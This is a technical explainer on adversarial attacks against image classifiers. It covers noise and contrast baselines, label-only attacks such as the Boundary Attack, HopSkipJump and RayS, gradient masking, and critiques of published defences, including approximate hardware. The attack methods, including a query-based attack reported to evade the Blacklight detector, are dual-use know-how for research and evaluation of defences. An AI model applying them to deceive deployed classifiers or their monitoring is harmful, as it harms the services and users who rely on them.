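PGD training may not help at all against perturbations outside the budget. The median length of Gaussian noise that fooled the PGD-trained digit network was 5.4, compared with 5.2 for the ordinary one. Salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels fully black or white, fooled the PGD-trained network much more easily. The ordinary network withstood a median of 44 changed pixels, and the PGD-trained one only 13.5. With at most 12 changed pixels, accuracy was 91% on the ordinary network and 56% on the PGD-trained one. No pixel moved by more than 0.3 during training, so training included no changes from black to white.

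Training a network on attacks in one norm partly protects it against attacks in another. In tests by Garaev and colleagues, a ResNet50 trained on L2 attacks kept 54% accuracy under L∞ PGD with a budget of 0.025, while one trained on L∞ attacks kept 68%.

A defence against gradient attacks can fail at that purpose and still help with ordinary image damage. Adversarial logit pairing trains a network to give similar class scores to an image and its adversarial version. Researchers soon bypassed it with stronger attacks. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested it on sequences of small changes, such as slight noise, blur, snow and rotation, and counted how often the network's predicted label changed. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of smaller photographs, the defence reduced these label changes by 41%. The sequences didn't include contrast reduction, so the result doesn't show whether the defence helps against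 it.

### What training on noise does for PGD

Training on one kind of noise may not even protect against other kinds. Geirhos and colleagues trained networks from scratch on distorted images, and each outperformed people on the distortion it was trained on. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise performed close to chance on uniform noise, although the two look similar to people. Other networks, trained on every distortion except one of these two kinds of noise, scored 11% to 14% on the missing kind, while a network trained on that kind scored above 70%.

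FGSM fooled the noise-trained digit networks of Goodfellow and colleagues on almost nine images in ten, about as often as it fooled a network trained without noise. BIM and PGD usually cause more errors than FGSM, so they would probably have fooled the noise-trained networks too.

The flat-boundary formula of Ford and colleagues gives the error rate under noise that noise training would have to reach to protect against an attack of a given size. On a CIFAR-10 image with a typical spread of gradient values, an L∞ attack with a budget of 8/255 is about as strong as an L2 attack of 1.4. To keep the boundary that far away, a network could err on at most about one in 10^43 draws of Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1. With σ = 0.5, an error rate of 0.3% would be enough, but noise that strong hides much of a small photograph, and a network is unlikely to label 99.7% of such images correctly.

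Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024), in *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, found the same split between robustness to noise and robustness to gradient attacks without training on noise. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with an added penalty that pushed the similarity between the representations of two images to match the similarity of their pixels. The networks became somewhat more robust to Gaussian noise and the Boundary Attack, but not to FGSM images made on an ordinary network.

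A stricter version of the penalty, which rounds each similarity to −1, 0 or 1, helped against all three but gave no protection against SimBA, an attack that changes one pixel or one frequency at a time and keeps each change that lowers the model's confidence in the correct class. Attias and colleagues found that the stricter penalty protects mainly against high-frequency changes, which vary sharply from one pixel to the next. Independent noise contains many such changes, so a network can learn to ignore much of it and still be vulnerable to smoother changes chosen by an attacker.

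## Attacks that learn from the label alone

Adaptive label-only attacks can show whether noise is weak because it doesn't use a gradient or because it doesn't adapt to the labels the model returns. On Schott and colleagues' ordinary digit network, the adaptive Boundary Attack needed changes only slightly larger than BIM's, while noise needed changes more than four times as large. Adapting to the labels therefore removed almost all of the difference in size, but adaptive attacks often need thousands of queries per image.

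### Why labels help only near the boundary

Nudging the pixels of the example image (0.8, 0.3, 0.5) one at a time never changes its label, so an attacker learns nothing about the three-pixel classifier's weights, (2, −1, 2).

The same test works at the decision boundary. Fading the image towards mid-grey brings it to (0.575, 0.45, 0.5), where the score is zero. From there, raising the first or third pixel gives the right label and raising the second gives the wrong one, so an attacker learns the sign of every weight from three labels. The attacker can then return to the clean image, lower the first and third pixels and raise the second, which is the FGSM direction. This reaches the boundary with an L2 change of 0.208, compared with 0.27 for the fade and 0.20 for the smallest possible change.

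### The Boundary Attack: a random walk

The attack that Brendel and colleagues designed starts with a large change and shrinks it:

1. Draw every pixel at random from its full range until the network mislabels the result.
2. Take a small random step sideways, keeping the distance from the original image the same.
3. Move a small fraction of the way towards the original.
4. Query the network. If the label is still wrong, keep the new image. Otherwise, go back to the previous one. Repeat from step 2.

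The attack adjusts both step sizes as it goes. If the boundary is nearly flat over the length of a sideways step, about half of these steps should leave the label wrong. If far fewer do, the attack shortens the sideways steps. It also shortens the inward steps when too many of them fail, and it has converged when they shrink to almost nothing.

Each sideways step is as random as a draw of repeated noise, but successful steps add up. Brendel and colleagues compared the result with three gradient attacks, including DeepFool and the Carlini & Wagner attack, an iterative method that also looks for a small L2 change. The table converts their medians to L2 lengths on a pixel scale of 0 to 1:

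| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 5.7 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| DeepFool | 1.8 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Carlini & Wagner | 1.3 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Boundary Attack | 1.7 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

On ResNet-50, DeepFool used about 7 forward and 37 backward passes per image. The Boundary Attack used 1.2 million forward passes, about 27,000 times as many in total, and its changes were still about 15% larger. Many of those passes go into the final refinements, so an almost imperceptible change takes far fewer.

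### HopSkipJump: a gradient direction from labels

The Boundary Attack throws away its failed steps, although each of them shows a direction that leads back to the correct class. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use those answers as well. Their attack also starts from a misclassified image, which it makes by blending the original with more and more uniform noise. It then repeats three steps:

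1. Run a binary search between the misclassified image and the original to find a point on the boundary.
2. Query many tiny random changes around that point and use the labels to estimate the boundary's normal, the direction perpendicular to it.
3. Step along the normal into the wrong class. In round t, the first step tried is the distance to the original divided by √t. If the label there is right, halve the step and try again.

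The third step moves the image farther from the original, but it also turns the line between them towards the boundary's normal. The next binary search can then find a boundary point closer to the original.

The estimate in the second step is

v = (1/B) × the sum of φ(x + δu) · u over B random unit vectors u

where x is the boundary point, δ is a small length, and φ is +1 if the network gives the wrong label and −1 if it gives the right one.

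To see why this recovers a gradient, let S be the highest wrong-class probability minus the correct-class probability. S is zero on the boundary, so for a small δ,

S(x + δu) ≈ δu · ∇S

The label shows whether S is positive, and therefore whether u points along ∇S or against it. Multiplying by φ reverses every probe that points against ∇S, so all the vectors in the sum have a positive component along it. These components add up, while the perpendicular components point in all directions and mostly cancel. Chen and colleagues prove that the expected direction of v approaches that of ∇S as δ shrinks to zero. In L∞, the attack instead steps along the sign of v, as FGSM steps along the sign of the gradient.

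How accurate the estimate is depends on the number of pixel values, d. Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, derive an approximation for a locally flat boundary. When the labels are reliable and x lies on the boundary, the cosine of the angle between v and the gradient is about

1 / √(1 + π(d − 1)/(2B))

The table compares this with repeated noise, which uses the single best of its hundred directions:

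| Pixel values | Cosine, best of 100 random draws | Cosine, 100 probes combined | Probes for a cosine of 0.5 | Probes for a cosine of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 410 | 5,200 |
| 3,072 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 1,600 | 21,000 |
| 150,528 | 0.006 | 0.02 | 79,000 | 1,000,000 |

Combining a hundred labels gives a direction about three times as well aligned as the best single draw, and the advantage grows quickly with more queries. On a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, about 50 probes give a cosine of 0.1, whereas it takes about 46 million independent random draws to have an even chance of finding one that good. Finding the boundary first takes about 18 queries per binary search at HopSkipJump's default precision.

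Having only labels instead of scores makes surprisingly little difference here. On an MNIST image, exact scores for the same hundred directions would raise the cosine only from 0.27 to 0.36.

Chen and colleagues measured how the median L2 change fell as the two attacks made more queries. Each cell gives the Boundary Attack first and HopSkipJump second:

| Network | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
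|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST | 6.14; 2.46 | 5.45; 1.67 | 1.50; 1.48 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 2.78; 0.56 | 2.34; 0.21 | 0.27; 0.13 |
| ResNet, ImageNet | 36.86; 9.75 | 31.95; 2.30 | 2.71; 0.84 |

With 5,000 queries, the Boundary Attack's median perturbation on digits was no smaller than the 5.2 that plain noise needed on Schott and colleagues' network. The attack improves too slowly for feedback to help much within that query limit.

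HopSkipJump can also match a gradient attack on the same network. With 50,000 queries and an L∞ limit of 0.3, it fooled a digit network trained with the method of Mądry and colleagues on 11.0% of images, compared with 7.4% for BIM. Chen and colleagues also say that HopSkipJump performs comparably to BIM and Carlini & Wagner on ImageNet after 10,000 to 15,000 queries. This comparison is looser because HopSkipJump could produce any wrong label, while the gradient attacks had to produce a chosen one, which is harder. When HopSkipJump also had to produce a chosen label, its median L∞ change after 20,000 queries was 0.091, about nine times BIM's 0.01.

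### RayS: a search over signs

*RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) finds adversarial examples without estimating a gradient. FGSM moves every pixel by the same amount, up or down, and PGD's L∞ solutions mostly have this form too, so RayS considers only directions in which every entry is +1 or −1. For each one, it measures how far the image must move before the label changes, and it looks for the direction with the shortest distance.

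The simplest version changes one sign at a time. On the three-pixel classifier, darkening all three pixels equally reaches the boundary at 0.20. RayS then tests each flip with one query at the current best distance:

- Brightening the first pixel instead gives the right label at 0.20, so RayS drops this direction.
- Brightening the second pixel instead gives the wrong label at 0.20, so the boundary must be closer. A binary search finds it at 0.12.
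- Brightening the third pixel as well gives the right label at 0.12, so RayS drops this direction too.

The result is FGSM's direction and minimum budget. The single query before each binary search saves most of the work, because a direction that fails it needs no further queries.

Flipping 150,528 signs one by one would still take too long. The full version first flips all the signs in the image together, then those in halves, quarters and smaller blocks. This works because neighbouring pixels often have gradients of the same sign.

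Chen and Gu attacked 1,000 correctly labelled images per network, with at most 10,000 queries for each image. The query counts are medians over successful attacks only:

| Network and L∞ budget | HopSkipJump | RayS | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 91.2%; 154 queries | 100%; 47 queries | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 99.7%; 714 | 99.8%; 344 | 100% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, 0.05 | 19.9%; 183 | 99.8%; 296 | 100% |
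| Inception v3, ImageNet, 0.05 | 23.7%; 362 | 98.9%; 370 | 100% |

On digits, RayS usually needed fewer than 100 queries, the number of draws that repeated noise makes by default. In the tests by Siddique and Hoque, L∞ noise of 0.5 still left their exact LeNet-5 with 95% accuracy. The networks differ, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. RayS's advantage comes partly from feedback, but also from moving every pixel by the full budget and trying large blocks first, which suits images better than independent noise does.

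HopSkipJump's low scores on ImageNet are hard to reconcile with its original results. Chen and colleagues reported a median L∞ change of 0.017 on a 50-layer ResNet after 5,000 queries, so the attack should have succeeded on more than half of their images at a budget of 0.05. They used only 100 images and a different setup, but RayS's lead over HopSkipJump on large photographs may be smaller than it appears in the table.

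Chen and Gu also tested five CIFAR-10 networks from papers on defences, this time with up to 40,000 queries per image. Robust accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.031 was:

| Defence | HopSkipJump | RayS | PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 76.8% | 54.0% | 50.6% |
| TRADES | 71.6% | 57.3% | 56.3% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 66.6% | 42.5% | 60.1% |
| Feature scattering | 70.0% | 44.5% | 70.4% |
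| Adversarial interpolation | 70.5% | 46.9% | 75.3% |

On the first two networks, RayS came within four points of PGD. On the other three, it found many errors that PGD missed. Chen and Gu suggest that PGD missed them because of its loss function. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class, so two images can have the same loss even if one is much closer to the decision boundary. RayS compares distances to that boundary directly.

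### The cost of larger images and query limits

Computing a gradient takes one forward and one backward pass regardless of image size, although each pass takes longer on a larger image. For the same accuracy, HopSkipJump needs a number of probes proportional to the input dimension d, or about 49 times as many for a 224 × 224 colour photograph as for a CIFAR-10 image. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, it still hadn't converged on ImageNet after 25,000 queries.

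The number of queries doesn't have to grow this fast with image size. RayS's median query count was lower on ResNet-50 than on the CIFAR-10 network, although the ImageNet images were 49 times as large. RayS was allowed a larger perturbation on ImageNet, but testing whole blocks of pixels also reduces the number of directions it has to search.

Online services limit how quickly a customer can send queries. Chen and colleagues cite a limit of 1,800 requests a minute for Google's image-recognition service at the time. At that rate, the Boundary Attack's 1.2 million queries for one image would take 11 hours, 10,000 queries would take under six minutes, and RayS's 296 queries would take ten seconds. A service might also notice a stream of nearly identical images and block the sender. To defend against all such attacks, Chen and colleagues suggest adding an "unknown" label for uncertain inputs,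 which would turn the boundary into a wide zone.

### When the labels are sometimes wrong

Random labels are another obstacle. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues took a digit network and replaced 5% or 10% of its answers with a random different label. The table shows how many times larger each attack's median L2 change became:

| Attack | 5% replaced | 10% replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 34 | 34 |
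| Boundary Attack, majority of 3 queries | 32 | 32 |
| HopSkipJump | 3.5 | 6.0 |
| HopSkipJump, majority of 3 queries | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| PopSkipJump | 1.05 | 1.08 |

A single wrong label can do lasting damage to the Boundary Attack. If the network mislabels an image that it would normally get right, the attack moves to that image and may end up well inside the correct class, where accurate labels lead it to reject nearly every further step. HopSkipJump is most vulnerable during its binary search, when a single wrong label can make it discard the half of the line that contains the boundary. A search on a digit takes about 15 queries, so at a 5% error rate roughly a third of searches would receive at least one misleading label.

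Averaging many probes is much less sensitive to wrong labels. If a share e of the labels is wrong in either direction, HopSkipJump's estimate needs 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many probes for the same accuracy, which is 23% more when e is 5%. PopSkipJump keeps the averaging but replaces the binary search with one that assigns probabilities to the possible boundary positions and noise levels and updates them after every answer. It then calculates how many probes it needs. On the digit network, its median number of queries rose by about a quarter, from 14,270 to 17,856 with 5% of labels wrong and 17,931 with 10%.

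Some kinds of randomness require far more queries. If a network picks its label at random according to its class probabilities, answers near the boundary are close to coin tosses, and a tiny probe barely changes the probability of each label. PopSkipJump therefore uses probes about 1,700 times as long as HopSkipJump's on CIFAR-10 images. At high noise levels, it may still need a million queries.

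Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested defences that deliberately randomise the network by adding noise to the image, cropping it at random or switching off random parts of the network. PopSkipJump found changes on the defended networks about as small as those HopSkipJump found on the same networks without the defence, so the defences slowed the attack but gave almost no other protection. In a smaller test on 100 digits and 50 photographs, with labels drawn from the class probabilities, PopSkipJump's changes were about as small as those of 50-step L2 PGD, which had access to the true gradients.

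### Faster attacks from 2025 and 2026

RayS is still in use, and *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) calls it a standard benchmark. Newer attacks are mostly designed to use queries more efficiently.

*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) adds momentum to the search for the direction in which the boundary is closest in L2 distance. The attack, ARS-OPT, turns the current direction slightly and queries the model with the image moved the old boundary distance along the new direction. If the label is wrong, the boundary is closer in that direction. ARS-OPT uses many such answers to estimate the gradient of the distance, as in HopSkipJump. Earlier attacks of this type estimated the gradient at the current direction, but ARS-OPT estimates it at a point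 farther along the path of its recent steps. A second version, PARS-OPT, also uses gradients from substitute models, so it needs more than the target's labels. Xu and colleagues report that their attacks needed fewer queries than 13 earlier ones on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, including against a model based on CLIP, which learns from both images and text.

For L∞, *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that RayS-style sign flipping approaches FGSM's direction with enough queries. It doesn't have to get very close, since earlier findings cited in the paper show that the correct signs for the top 20% to 30% of gradient entries are enough to fool networks on more than 70% of images.

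DPAttack, from Liu and colleagues, improves on RayS in two ways. It chooses its first direction from the mix of coarse and fine detail in the clean image, which takes no queries, whereas RayS starts by moving every pixel the same way. It also keeps regions of pixels with matching signs together when it flips them. RayS cuts the image into equal blocks, and if a block contains pixels that should move in opposite directions, their effects partly cancel. Liu and colleagues report higher success rates with fewer queries than earlier label-only attacks, with the clearest gains when few queries are allowed. They also report that Blacklight, a defence designed to detect attacks from their sequences of queries, detected none of DPAttack's attacks.

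## When noise or contrast reduction exposes what gradient attacks miss

In Chen and Gu's tests, RayS found many errors on three defended CIFAR-10 networks that 100 steps of PGD had missed, even though RayS used only the network's predicted labels and PGD had full access to the network. Such results usually point to gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist but the gradients don't lead to them. Repeated noise and contrast reduction use no gradients, so masking can't stop them. They are much weaker than RayS, but they take little compute and are sometimes enough to show that a claim of robustness is false.

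### How a network loses its gradient

Some networks, such as those trained on FGSM images, can learn to mask their gradients. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) studies masking that results from the design of a defence and identifies three causes: steps with no useful derivative, randomness, and gradients that vanish or explode.

Rounding, for example, has no useful derivative. Suppose the three-pixel classifier rounds every pixel to one decimal place before computing its score. The example image (0.8, 0.3, 0.5) stays the same, so its score is still 0.6. But rounding removes a tiny change to any pixel, so the gradient is zero for all three. With an L∞ budget of 0.2, BIM takes the sign of zero at every step and returns the clean image. Yet the image (0.6, 0.5, 0.3) is within the budget, and its score of −0.4 gives it the wrong label.

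PGD starts at a random point and, with a zero gradient, never leaves it, so each run amounts to one draw of uniform noise. This classifier mislabels 3.7% of such draws, so a hundred draws would include at least one success 98% of the time. Repeated noise therefore beats a single run of PGD here, although the rounding has made the classifier only slightly more robust, raising the smallest L∞ change that fools it from 0.12 to just over 0.15.

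Athalye and colleagues get past such steps with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack keeps the rounding on the forward pass but replaces it with a smooth function on the backward pass. Since rounding barely changes a pixel, the replacement can return the pixel unchanged. This restores the three-pixel classifier's original gradient, and BIM reaches (0.6, 0.5, 0.3). Using the replacement on the forward pass as well made the attack many times less effective against one defence and useless against another.

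Randomness causes a different problem. If a network randomly crops each image before classifying it, a single gradient is zero for every pixel outside that crop, and the next query may use a different crop. Averaging the gradient over many random crops at each step solves this by giving a direction that works for most of them.

Gradients vanish or explode when a defence passes the image through many stages in a row, because the chain rule multiplies one factor per stage. Fifty factors of 0.1 give 10^−50, which the computer rounds to zero. Some defences use such a chain to move an image towards the nearest "natural" one before classifying it. Athalye and colleagues avoid the chain by searching only among images that the defence would leave unchanged. A saturated loss also produces a zero gradient, even when there is only one stage.

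### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations. All nine papers claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the network, but none offered a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues' attacks broke six of these completely, reducing accuracy to between 0% and 9% when the defences were tested without the adversarial training that some papers had added. The seventh, a defence for handwritten digits, kept 55% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues say that its underlying principle gives no protection, but that imperfections in the working system kept their best attack from succeeding.

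The two defences without masking were both forms of adversarial training. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.031. The other defence kept 15% at 0.015, which shows that a network can have useful gradients and still be easy to fool.

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masking:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones.
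- Attacks without gradients succeed more often than attacks with them.
- An attack with no limit on the change still fails on some images.
- Random search, with 100,000 or more points, finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

They add that these signs may not catch every case. Whether the signs appear also depends on the norm and the images. Athalye and colleagues saw no masking in adversarial training on CIFAR-10 in L∞. But Schott and colleagues found the second sign in L2 on the PGD-trained digit network, where the Boundary Attack needed much smaller changes than BIM.

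Two of the signs are not evidence of bad gradients when the attack is contrast reduction. Even on a network with good gradients, contrast reduction can fail on some images at any budget, and it can be less effective at a larger budget.

### What a noise test can prove

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote a checklist for researchers who propose defences. The group included Goodfellow, Kurakin and Mądry, who helped introduce FGSM, BIM and PGD, and Rauber and Brendel, who helped build Foolbox. The paper treats BIM and PGD as so similar that running both is less useful than running one of them and a different kind of attack.

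Carlini and colleagues recommend at least one gradient-free attack and one that uses only labels. Score-based attacks can fail when a defence hides or rounds its scores, but a defence is less likely to block a label-only attack by accident. They also advise comparing the results image by image. The gradient-free attack should succeed on very few images where the gradient attack fails, even if the gradient attack does better on average. Networks with random components are an exception, because they also hindered the gradient-free attacks of the time.

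Carlini and colleagues suggest trying at least 10,000 random noise draws per image, a hundred times Foolbox's default, and checking that noise succeeds less often than the gradient attack. They list the 10,000-draw test among the checks that only some evaluations need. A more thorough version uses a few hundred thousand draws on each of about a hundred images. It starts with large changes and, after each success, accepts only smaller ones.

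When added noise fools a network, the altered image proves the failure, no matter how the attacker found it. Anyone can measure the change and query the network again. One such image disproves robustness only for the photograph it came from. To lower a published robust accuracy of 60%, noise has to fool the network on some of the images counted as robust.

If additive noise fails to fool a model, that proves very little about the model's robustness. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random cases. A million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding the failure, and a hundred tests have a chance of one in ten million. An attacker who searches for it deliberately might find it immediately.

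The flat-boundary formula shows that the decision boundary may still be close to an image when every noise draw fails. If all n draws fail, we can be 95% confident that the true success rate per draw is below about 3/n, which is 3% for 100 draws and 0.003% for 100,000. On a CIFAR-10 photograph, with L2 noise that uses the whole budget, 100 failed draws rule out only a boundary closer than 3% of the budget, and 100,000 rule out only one closer than 7%. If the boundary were at 10%, FGM could cross it with a perturbation of that size, while 100,000 noise draws would almost certainly all fail.

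A failed contrast reduction attack proves even less, since it tests only a single line from the image to grey. But at an L∞ budget of 0.5, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, contrast reduction can turn every image the same grey, so robust accuracy can't be higher than the share of the most common class. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking results against limits like this one, and they give another for L2 distance on MNIST. The median distance from a digit to the most similar image with a different label is less than 9, so no classifier can have a median robustness above that.

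Adaptive label-only attacks such as RayS, which researchers still use in 2026, are far more sensitive than noise at detecting gradient masking. Noise and contrast tests still serve their original purpose of measuring how well a network handles ordinary image damage. When researchers claim that a defence makes a network robust in general, Carlini and colleagues suggest testing it with Gaussian noise of increasing strength and a set of common corruptions, as long as the network wasn't trained on them.

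### Planting an error for the attack to find

When an attack fails, either the network is robust or the attack is too weak. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, designed a test to tell these apart. They change the network so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then run the same attack on it. For each clean image, the test has four steps:

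1. Draw random images around the clean one, some well inside the budget and some exactly at its edge.
2. Pass them all through the original network except for its last layer.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes, "inside" and "edge", until it separates the two groups perfectly. If it can't, skip the image.
4. Attack the new network, starting from the clean image.

Every image in the "edge" group is now an adversarial example within the budget. An attack that can't find one is too weak to support a claim about the original network. The test keeps the layers that might mask the gradient, so it can detect their effect. In the rounding example, BIM would again get a zero gradient and miss the planted images.

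This test uses random noise as a baseline. If the original attack is PGD with 100 steps, Zimmermann and colleagues also try 100 random images from within the perturbation budget. If these often succeed, the planted errors were easy to find, and PGD's success in finding them is weak evidence that it is a strong attack.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defences, and the original evaluations of 11 failed it. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defences. Zimmermann's team found serious problems in the evaluations of the other two and broke both with stronger attacks. Failing the test doesn't prove that a defence is weak, but it means the evaluation gives no reason to trust the defence. Passing doesn't prove robustness either, because the planted error may be easier to reach than the original network's errors.

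Some defences add a detector that rejects suspicious images. An attack could pass the ordinary test by ignoring the detector, so Zimmermann and colleagues also require a suitable attack to pass a reversed version, in which it must find an image that the detector rejects.

### Approximate hardware: robustness or masking?

*Defensive Approximation*, the paper that Siddique and Hoque set out to check, reports that an inexact multiplier protects networks from many kinds of attack. The multiplier leaves out the carry when it adds partial products, and in 96% of the test multiplications its result was too large in magnitude. On digit classification, the success rate of PGD fell from 100% on an exact LeNet-5 to 0% on an approximate one with the same weights.

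HopSkipJump's success rate also fell from 100% to 0%. This attack looks like a good test of whether masking explains the drop, because it estimates a direction from labels and should still have fooled the approximate network if its gradients were merely masked.

This result says almost nothing about masking, because neither attack ran on the approximate network. The attacker queried that network for labels, trained a substitute on them and then made all the adversarial images on the substitute. PGD therefore followed the substitute's gradients, and HopSkipJump searched for the substitute's boundary. A separate test used images made on the exact network. The success rates against the approximate LeNet-5 were:

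| Attack | Images made on the exact network | Images made on a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 12% | 22% |
| PGD | 28% | 0% |
| DeepFool | 17% | 25% |
| Carlini & Wagner | 1% | 0% |
| Boundary Attack | 17% | 27% |
| HopSkipJump | 2% | 0% |

HopSkipJump and the Carlini & Wagner attack both look for the smallest change that works, so a small shift in the boundary is enough to restore the right label. That could explain their low rates in both columns, though DeepFool and the Boundary Attack also look for small changes and did better. The results suggest that an attacker who doesn't know about the hardware will often fail, but they don't show how the network would do against one who does.

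All eight attacks in the substitute test, including the six above, fooled the exact network 100% of the time. This is also surprising, because images made on a substitute usually fail at least occasionally. Perhaps the test included only images that fooled the exact network.

*Defensive Approximation* includes some direct attacks, but only DeepFool and Carlini & Wagner on a few images, because simulating the hardware was so slow that each adversarial image took five to six days. Both attacks succeeded but needed larger changes than on the exact network. The average L2 difference was 5.12 for DeepFool and 1.23 for Carlini & Wagner. If the samples are comparable, most of DeepFool's difference must come from the attack working badly, because Carlini & Wagner found much smaller changes.

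The same group ran faster direct tests with a 16-bit version of the multiplier. *Defending with Errors* (Guesmi, Alouani and colleagues, 2022) reports accuracies on digits of about 80% under FGSM and 85% under PGD, both with an L∞ budget of 0.5. Pixels run from 0 to 1, so this budget is enough to turn every image a uniform grey. If the ten digits are equally common in the test, true robust accuracy can't be above 10%. At least 75 of the 85 points therefore come from PGD's failure to find adversarial examples, which a full contrast reduction would have exposed without using gradients.

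The results show other warning signs. PGD did less damage than FGSM, both on digits and on CIFAR-10, where accuracy at a budget of 0.06 was 90% under PGD and 80% under FGSM. Some images kept their correct label whatever the budget. Guesmi and colleagues explain that these images have input gradients of almost zero, so the attack can't make progress. They count this as part of the protection, although it is also gradient masking.

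They also argue that the approximate network is harder to fool because it is more confident. The gap in probability between the correct class and the runner-up was above 0.8 for 74.5% of digits, compared with less than 20% on the exact network. But scaling up the class scores raises confidence without moving the decision boundary, and a multiplier whose products are usually too large may have a similar effect.

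Guesmi and colleagues partly accept the objection. They write that the approximate multiplication has no proper derivative, which makes it hard to design an attack for it. But its errors are always the same for a given input, so they believe an attacker could replace it with a smooth function when computing gradients. This is essentially BPDA, and the exact network is an obvious replacement because it has the same weights. To counter this, they propose making the errors random. An attacker would then need to average gradients over many runs, as Athalye and colleagues do against other random defences.

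A direct label-only attack would be a simpler test. With parallel computing, the simulated LeNet-5 took nine seconds to classify an image. In Chen and Gu's tests, RayS needed a median of 47 queries on the ordinary digit network, which would take about seven minutes at that speed. A hundred draws of noise would take 15 minutes, and HopSkipJump with 5,000 queries would take 12.5 hours.

Other studies of inexact hardware don't settle the question. Bhattacharjee, Moitra and Panda (2021), in *Efficiency-driven Hardware Optimization for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks*, tested networks with memory errors and with imprecise analogue circuits. On the analogue circuits, FGSM and PGD reduced accuracy by roughly 10 to 20 points less than they did in software. Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute this protection to gradient obfuscation. In the memory tests, they computed the gradient without the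 errors, so the attack was designed for a different network from the one it was tested on.

Askarizadeh, Farahmand and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring DNN Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks Using Approximate Multipliers*, ran FGSM, BIM and PGD on networks with six other approximate multipliers. They report accuracy gains of around 10 points at some budgets on two large CIFAR-10 networks, but one multiplier lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by up to 30 points. On LeNet-5, the gains they describe were 1.5625 points, or one image in 64, and under L∞ attacks no approximate version generally beat the exact network at budgets of 0.15 and above.
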